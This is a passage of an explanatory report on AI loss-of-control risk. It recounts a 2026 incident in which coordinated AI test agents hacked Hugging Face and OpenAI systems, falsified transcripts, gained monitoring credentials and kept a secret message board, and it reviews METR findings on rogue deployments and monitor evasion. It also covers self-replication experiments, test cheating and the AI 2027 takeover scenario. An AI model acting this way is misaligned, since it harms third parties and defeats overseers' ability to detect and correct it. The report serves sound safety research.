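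Several agents took the risk. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that were running out of budget, and some recruiters applied heavy pressure. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated before agreeing: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In a different experiment, an agent volunteered to try to reset its machine, announced the test and never reported back. The others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

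This was less selfless than it sounds, because many of the volunteers thought they were poisoned or had little time left, and so had little to lose. The agent that first proposed the reporting program removed its own version minutes before submitting, having estimated a gain of less than 5% against a risk of perhaps more than 20%. But METR also found many agents sharing discoveries that did not help with their own task, and did not notice any that used others' work without contributing. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview series, points out that an agent with nothing left to gain could also have told a human what was going on, but these agents helped the group instead.

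### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosts datasets and records of earlier test runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Some also thought that part of the test might run there. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left public, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal data.

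Once another agent had confirmed the discovery, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. METR found that, among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack expanded, the share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a production server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

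METR classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Most gave several reasons: 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 25 cited direct assignments, and 21 cited helping peers or the group. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30%. OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as looking for answers. The difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer in order to deceive it is working against oversight, while one that steals answers only wants a shortcut. METR's classification is somewhat uncertain because the investigators didn't have time to check it closely.

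### Did any agent object or warn a human?

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The model could evidently recognise limits and keep to them. One agent refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied, although both were using a machine that agents had broken into.

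No agent in METR's records warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job. Others noted there was no user to tell and didn't look for another way to report. A few raised their concerns on the message board, treating the other agents as the authority. The condition that agents "at least do not expose one another" therefore held without any agreement to keep quiet. Nobody has shown whether a clearly marked channel to a human would have changed this.

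The agents also falsified some records. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) and thinks the true figure is somewhat higher. The alterations it found were small, obvious tests. In their written reasoning, the agents discussed deceiving the automated scorer, and very rarely discussed deceiving people. In the clearest attempts to mislead people, agents attached innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious changes in Hugging Face's code. OpenAI says the falsifications it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to compare with METR's finding, because METR saw altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it.

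### How the attack ended

Nobody is known to have stopped the attack at its height. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the eleven that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Some noticed that their credentials had stopped working and wrote that they would wait. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

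OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. The agents had also regained administrator control of OpenAI's software store on July 13, and testing continued.

### The third group reaches OpenAI's systems

On July 19, agents in one test broke out onto the machine running it. In a separate test that day, agents found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to restore administrator access. These agents ran on a different research model, from the same family as OpenAI's upcoming Astra. METR also saw signs that later agents had rediscovered the old board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

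According to OpenAI, agents gained full control of a cluster in its research environment that day and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also took over parts of the system running their test. However, an OpenAI researcher quoted by the Dwarkesh Podcast said that these machines were separate from the ones with access to model weights.

The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 17:34 an agent captured a flag by exploiting the test software, and three minutes later responders began stopping the tests. The next day they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which connected the two incidents. By July 23 OpenAI had locked away the research model family's weights and reported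 that the family was shut down, but on July 29 it found one more version still running.

The activity had resumed twice. The second group of agents had learned in training to use improvised channels, and the third found useful files. Neither resumption depended on a particular agent surviving. To end this kind of activity permanently, a developer has to deal with both the model's weights and whatever the agents leave behind.

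### What the investigators could and could not see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They first worked from transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity, and later received enough to cover a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. OpenAI set the period under study, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some judgement calls during editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

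The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

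The basic counts are fairly solid. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. Claims about motives are weaker. METR also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The first and third groups were largely outside its remit, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about what happened inside the company.

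### More than halfway to a takeover?

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes the incident as the rise and fall of three secret "AI civilizations". It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators and the source of the compute estimates that Karnofsky used. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. She expects rapid advances in the following six months and is not sure there will be another warning before it is too late.

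The records support part of this. Many agents pursued a goal that OpenAI would reject, strongly enough to override explicit instructions, and they worked together on it. These are the first two conditions for lock-in. The evidence for the third, persistence, is mixed, because the activity came back twice, but responders began stopping the tests within hours of finally understanding the problem. The incident provides almost no evidence about decisive power or permanence. Cotra's phrase "of the way" is also hard to interpret, because the second half, from controlling some servers to overruling governments, may be far harder than the first.

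Cotra is partly concerned about what a similar group could do from a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company, a scenario that AI 2027 explores. The July agents were not strictly a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started them and was paying for their compute, though it had not approved what they were doing.

The agents also showed little sign of aims that would outlast the test. Some accepted experiments that were likely to end their runs, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. Neither report describes agents copying their weights, although the podcast essay notes that the public evidence doesn't exclude it. The agents expressed no hostility to people. They damaged Hugging Face because doing so seemed useful, which is how the instrumental convergence thesis predicts harm will arise.

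Cooperation was also easy for these agents, because one agent's passing score took nothing away from another's, and a trick that fooled the scorer could help them all. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how rival copies like Carlsmith's egoists would behave. It is better evidence about a large workforce of agents with compatible goals, which AI companies are trying to build.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to describing AI agents as plotting or forming civilizations. Newport describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and does it. If a company lets thousands of such steps run unsupervised, Newport argues, the results will drift from what the company wanted, and the company is to blame for the damage. Newport originally explained the "swarm" as a program splitting one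 job among helpers, as many coding tools do, but acknowledged in a September 1 correction that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. In doing so, Newport conceded the fact that matters most for Karnofsky's argument, that nobody had assigned these agents to work together.

Newport adds that training the model to cooperate may have made the messages somewhat predictable. That is plausible but not very reassuring, because companies want agents that collaborate and will keep training them to do it.

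Newport has a better case about the agents' written reasoning. Studies have found that language models sometimes give plausible reasons that have nothing to do with how they reached an answer, and stories about rebellious AI in the training data can influence what they write. METR's claims about excitement and altruism depend heavily on such text, but the break-ins, the assignments and the message counts do not. The agents' stated worry about a second check also fits their behaviour, since they carried on for days after they had the flags.

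Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" anthropomorphizes them and obscures important issues. One of those issues is how companies run their agents. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test when run with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

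The podcast essay replies that the vocabulary matters less than whether more capable models could manipulate the training of their successors. That seems right, and dropping the word "civilization", which suggests a lasting community with its own purposes, loses little. These were mostly short-lived agents with the same exam to pass. But an account that mentions only loops and prompts leaves out the division of labour, and it is hard to explain how the attack grew so quickly without it.

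### Later disclosures

By September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice doesn't necessarily mean that agents broke in, because OpenAI also sends one when it cannot tell whether the information they accessed was meant to be public. The company was searching about 50 petabytes of records, which cost more than $500,000 a day. It had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but expected to send more notices.

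The other cases vary widely. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that some are what OpenAI calls "agent spam", or unwanted posts on other people's websites. In June an agent researching public spending on medicine bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal, and the authorities heard about it only in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a new disclosure framework, including one about the removal of an "obligation to be subservient".

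Two cases suggest that agents deceive people as well as automated scorers. Techdirt recounts that OpenAI's agents had used an old German-language wiki as a message board, and that in May some began posting under a name almost identical to its administrator's. When a moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name beginning "ZZZ".

In the other case, during security tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

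METR notes reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable capabilities. Anyone with enough hardware can run agents on an open-source model, and OpenAI's new monitoring will not cover them.

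## METR's 2026 assessment: could agents keep running without permission?

OpenAI's agents in July 2026 ran mostly on machines that OpenAI had given them, whereas agents in a rogue deployment would have to find and keep their own compute. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published two months earlier, was the first systematic study of whether agents inside AI companies could do that. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

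### Access to four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Each also shared unpublished information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

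METR assessed whole companies, whereas outside evaluators usually test a single model around the time of its release. A company may rely internally on a model it never sells, and a misbehaving agent's chances of running without permission depend on the company's security as well as on the model.

The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own unpublished information. Any of them could also have left the pilot without METR announcing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its conclusions.

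METR bases its assessment on six key facts, which it groups into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards).

### Means, motive and opportunity

Agents were already doing a significant amount of engineering work at AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Where agents could easily check their progress, as in rewriting a program or looking for security flaws, they finished projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. In one test, a METR researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting around Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at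 identifying which plans were effective, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from a careers nonprofit.

METR found that agents given very hard tasks routinely cheated to finish them or to look as if they had. On one programming task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. On another task, it was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but its account was out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, so it found a free model online and used that instead. An agent could also take extra compute just to complete a task, without any wish for independence.

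METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also describes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from participating companies that shared them anonymously. METR graded each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Agents did both in 25 incidents, and in 5 they took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

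These incidents can't be used to estimate how often such behavior occurs. METR chose its own 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, a count that may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Companies may also have missed or withheld worse cases. Subject to those limits, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario.

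As for opportunity, the most capable models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors could read it. Real monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or evaded its monitors with modest effort. Nobody monitored his notes, which gave him a big advantage over a real agent. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had covered his notes too. Rein also estimated that Anthropic would catch a rogue model within a few days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take so many actions to achieve anything.

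### Starting a rogue deployment and making it last

METR judged that agents at all four companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. An agent could take about as much compute as the employee it worked for could use. According to 80,000 Hours, a small unmonitored setup at Anthropic might run about one copy of a frontier model. An employee who wasn't looking closely could miss it.

A robust deployment would have to survive people who were looking. METR considered whether agents could hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, and whether they could keep it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. It concluded that they could do neither. They would have needed at least four things:

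| Requirement | What agents had in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compute | A little, borrowed from an employee's account |
| Money | No sign that they could earn it unaided |
| Concealment | Enough to avoid casual notice, but not an investigation |
| Competence over weeks | Strong technical skills, but frequent errors of judgement |

The last of these was the most serious gap. An agent in hiding has to work out what is monitoring it, keep its credentials valid, and set up backups without leaving a trail in billing records or network logs. If investigators arrive, all the records have to be consistent. Agents in METR's tests disguised suspicious commands in ways that made them stand out more, and gave incoherent justifications.

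A low error rate would not be enough either. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of avoiding exposure each time it does something risky. Its chance of remaining hidden is about 37% after 100 such actions and less than 1% after 500. Mistakes matter less in most engineering work, because an agent can run a test, see it fail and try again.

There is less evidence about money. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000, and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. But agents hiding inside a company may not need to earn anything, because the company is already paying for the compute. If they have to rent servers elsewhere, both money and access to the model weights become important. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights. Google planned to require several approvals, and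 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta.

METR's conclusion depends on the company making a serious effort. Even poor concealment can work for weeks if nobody puts the evidence together, as happened with OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### What METR expected next

METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months", and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. No second Frontier Risk Report seems to have appeared by early December, but METR has published several narrower assessments, with mixed findings.

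In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, using updated answers to the questionnaire from the pilot. METR detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure, because the result depended heavily on how METR treated it.

Agents had apparently improved less at concealment. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) wrote in October that agents still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in the agents' reasoning and in logs. Rein argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display this evidence as critical security infrastructure, because a more capable agent could tamper with them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly claims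 that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

METR has reviewed two sections of that report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. METR had much more access for its review of the section on AI systems that automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

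The public can't check much of the reasoning behind that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic problem in the lack of settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure as they improved.

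None of these updates repeats the comparison of means, motive and opportunity across four companies, so the early 2026 finding is a poor guide to what the strongest models could do by the end of the year.

### Can agents copy themselves to other computers?

To get beyond a company's reach, agents would need to run on computers the company doesn't control. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests that splits this ability into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing a model on new machines, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, given ten tries at each.

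An agent that succeeds once in 15 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But its chance of completing four such tasks in a row, with one try at each, would be about 1 in 50,000. RepliBench scored the tasks separately, so it did not measure whether an agent could complete them in sequence.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research did measure this. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy responded to requests. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

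| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 (33%) |

Only nine months separate the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. However, the researchers gave the Claude and GPT models the weights of a Qwen model to copy, because those models' own weights are secret. The Qwen models, which are open-weight and so can be downloaded by anyone, did copy their own weights. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%.

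Some models failed most often after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only eight. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37 runs, but most of its copies never answered a request. The larger Qwen model often failed when it handed the copying to a second agent. These look like ordinary engineering problems, and Opus 4.6 had overcome most of them.

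Copies could also make further copies. In one trial, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India, in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment. The trial showed that such a chain is possible, but in repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, only 9% of runs succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third.

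The test conditions favoured the agents. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and its login details were easy for an intruder to find. The agents also knew which machine to attack. On the internet, they would have to find a vulnerable server with enough memory and suitable AI chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck.

A population of copies can grow even if most attempts at copying fail, as long as each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. At a 6% success rate, that takes 17 attempts per copy, and at 37% it takes three.

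The higher rate comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), in which researchers released a self-spreading program into an isolated virtual network. The program used an open-weight model that fits on a single AI chip. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that it correctly identified weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them in about 53% of those cases, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it had gained access. Multiplying the three gives about 37%. Individual attacks failed easily, but different copies kept retrying the difficult machines until one succeeded. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the copying step, where Palisade's agents had often struggled, so the 88% isn't evidence that agents could copy themselves without such tools.

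Both experiments leave much of METR's robustness problem untested, because the agents didn't have to pay for their machines or outlast defenders for weeks. RAND has assessed the separate problem of removing agents that have already spread.

### What agents do when nobody tells them to

Palisade's agents copied models because a person had told them to, so the results show that they could do it but not whether they would try unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, the success rate in the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts.

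In some experiments, models have tried to copy themselves without being directly told to. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given a chance to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half the models they tested tried to replicate when put under operational pressure and given access to a suitable group of servers.

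An agent may copy itself without valuing its own survival. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which an agent must keep a service running while an automated process regularly shuts down parts of the service. Starting another copy is then a sensible way to do the job. The danger is that the agent might keep making copies after it reaches a resource limit or is told not to spread.

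In ordinary use, the documented problems are smaller. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. In the subset from a public dataset, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. At that rate, a million sessions would include about 19,000 serious cases of weakened monitoring. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes security tests at the UK institute in which some agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. They did not break out of their test environments, but the institute had given them internet access and turned off some safeguards.

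Unprompted overreach is thus well documented, but unprompted replication has mostly appeared under conditions that researchers set up to encourage it. This fits METR's view that agents misbehave mainly to finish a task. The pattern is less reassuring for long tasks, because extra copies would often help an agent finish them.

### How good is the evidence?

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review that grades 19 studies. The studies cover eight properties that could help an AI system escape control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal in training), persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Situational awareness means that a model can identify what it is and its circumstances, including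 whether it is being tested.

Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They graded each point "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautionary grades made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", and mostly reasonable grades made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on which way the result pointed. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

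The reviewers rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, and kept its rating under stricter grading. They rated situational awareness weakly implausible because models failed the tests in the strongest study. They rated replication speculative because the only two studies gave conflicting evidence. In one, Pan and colleagues had a model copy itself when it already had access to the target. The reviewers counted the other, RepliBench, as evidence against the ability because models fell short on some necessary tasks.

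The replication rating already looks out of date. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so they did not grade Palisade's experiments. If those received the same cautionary grades, two positive studies would outweigh one negative, and the review's rules would probably raise replication to weakly plausible. The rating for situational awareness may also be out of date, given how much OpenAI's agents reasoned in July 2026 about how their test was scored.

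The gaps the review identifies are harder to fix. The review gave none of the studies a "reasonable" grade for whether its results would hold in the real world. Many relied on artificial crises or strong hints about what the model should want, so a model might have been playing a role or following instructions. Most also examined one property at a time, although an agent trying to survive would need several at once. Neither replication study tested whether an agent could keep going through a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

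Some of this evidence may never exist. Researchers can't responsibly release a self-copying agent on the internet to see how long it lasts, so Uuk and colleagues expect a limit on how realistic such tests can be. They also recommend reporting incidents after deployment, but warn that people might not detect the most severe ones or be able to recover from them.

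## AI 2027: from misaligned research agents to permanent control

Misaligned agents may gain lasting power without escaping to other computers. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), the agents stay on their developer's servers and do most of the work they are given. They gain control because people trust them with more and more work.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, published AI 2027 as one possible future. It based the scenario on trends in AI progress, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. At the time, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people at nearly everything, but their median estimates were later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower.

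### Research that outruns its overseers

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, focuses on agents that speed up AI research, so each generation helps build the next. In early 2026, Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as with people alone, because coding is no longer the main bottleneck.

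By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, and each is a better AI researcher than any human. There are far fewer copies than Karnofsky imagined, but their combined thinking speed equals that of 15 million people. OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Even in the spring, people needed several days to check what Agent-3 did in one day, so the company uses older models to monitor newer ones.

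People also can't follow the new models' reasoning. From Agent-3 onwards, the models reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that they feed back into themselves instead of words. This could carry over 1,000 times as much information as text. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the agents that automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English.

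Agent-4's goals go wrong because OpenBrain rewards it mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where it can check the answer. Agent-4 comes to want to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, since that happens all the time in research, but the copies protect themselves as a group. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents behaved a little like this when they risked their own runs to help the group, though their project went no further than a test.

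OpenBrain then has Agent-4 help design its successor, Agent-5, which is supposed to follow the company's written rules. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead, and deliberately does poor work on any safety research that might expose the plan. The researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its safety work, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes for signs of deception inside the model also raise alarms, but they are known to give false ones. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China's leading developer two months behind.

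### Two endings, one vote

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so two members changing sides would turn one into the other.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the majority keeps Agent-4 in use. OpenBrain retrains it slightly, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 finishes building Agent-5. By November 2027, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share one memory. Of the older models monitoring them, only Agent-4 is capable enough to understand them, and it is on their side. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could attempt a coup but doesn't, because people could probably still shut it down. *AI 2027* suggests that December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control.

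Little looks wrong at that point. In 2028 Agent-5 manages the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs to it, and fear of China leads the armed forces to give it a larger role. By the end of the year, factories it directs make a million robots a month. China's main AI has different misaligned goals, but in 2029 the two systems agree to design a joint successor, Consensus-1, under what people believe is a peace treaty. Consensus-1 replaces both, so no rival is left. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have got in the way of its expansion.

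Lock-in therefore happens roughly two and a half years before the catastrophe. Meanwhile, poverty ends, most diseases become curable, and people trust the AIs more with each peaceful week. The few who still object have only circumstantial evidence, and their earlier warnings have not come true.

In the slowdown ending, the majority votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so they have to communicate in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies tell contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is also misaligned, but people can now see what it is planning, and they use what they learn to build an aligned successor.

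People keep control in the slowdown ending, but only a committee of ten to twenty members holds it. "AI 2027" does not recommend this ending as a plan, and the race ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible. The slowdown also depends on cutting off communication between copies, which was harder in practice. After OpenAI erased its agents' first message board in July 2026, other agents had a new one running within days.

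### Cotra's route through one company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of that incident, described a similar route in August 2026, but hers starts with a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents sets up a hidden operation inside an AI company and compromises the systems that could detect it. The company keeps supplying compute and training better models, and the group recruits those models and tries to keep them loyal. As the company hands more of its work to its agents, the group gains control of the company and the development of later AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the company's AI, which would let the group seize state power.

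Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to start such a deployment by about the end of February 2027. This would be only the first step toward a takeover, for which she gives no date. She was also referring to this route, in which agents first take over the AI company, when she said the July incident felt more than halfway to a takeover.

| Step | *AI 2027* | Cotra's route | Evidence by late 2026 |
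|---|---|---|---|
| Agents speed up AI research | Up to 50 times by September 2027 | Rapid progress continues | **Partly observed.** METR estimates a much smaller speed-up at Anthropic. |
| Agents cooperate on an unauthorised goal | Agent-4's copies scheme together | Agents form a hidden group | **Observed.** OpenAI's agents did this to cheat on a test. |
| A hidden group lasts inside a company | Not needed, as Agent-4 works openly | The first step | **Conjectured.** METR thought small deployments were plausible in early 2026, but not robust ones. |
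| Agents weaken oversight | Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity | The group compromises monitoring | **Partly observed.** OpenAI's agents altered transcripts and obtained credentials for a monitoring tool. |
| Later models serve earlier ones | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 | The group recruits new models | **Conjectured.** Later agents have reused earlier agents' files, which is much less than choosing a successor's goals. |
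| Agents control the company | Agent-5 manipulates its leaders | The company delegates most of its work | **Conjectured.** OpenAI could still stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. |
| Agents gain state power | Officials and armies depend on Agent-5 | Officials and armies depend on compromised systems | **Conjectured.** |

The evidence is strongest for the early steps, but both routes also depend on the later ones. The step in which later models serve earlier ones matters most for permanence, because it would carry a misaligned goal through every upgrade. If a company retired a misaligned model, its replacement would pursue the same goal.

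### A model of the oversight race

In both stories, people lose control because AI's ability to avoid oversight improves faster than its ability to help people oversee it. In 2026, David Johnston of the research group EleutherAI built a mathematical model of this race. It divides AI's work on building new AI into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, and uncooperative work, which makes later systems harder to oversee. Those later systems tend to make their own successors harder to oversee too.

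The main variables are:

- **q**, the uncooperative share of the work, which starts at 5%. Johnston assumes that developers detect about half of all misbehaviour and takes 2.5% as the observed rate.
- **m** and **e**, the accumulated tools for catching misbehaviour and the accumulated ways for it to go unnoticed. Developers observe a fraction m ÷ (m + e) of it.
- **f**, the smaller fraction that they have also fixed, which starts at about 28%.
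- **k**, or leakage, the share of cooperative work that produces uncooperative systems by accident. The central estimate is 6.2%.
- **r**, how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. The central estimate is 1, which means equally well.

Once people do a negligible share of the work, the uncooperative share of new work is

U = (1 − f) × [k(1 − q) + rq] ÷ F,

where F is total new production after subtracting work that safety filters destroy. If U is greater than q, the uncooperative share grows. If U is smaller, it shrinks.

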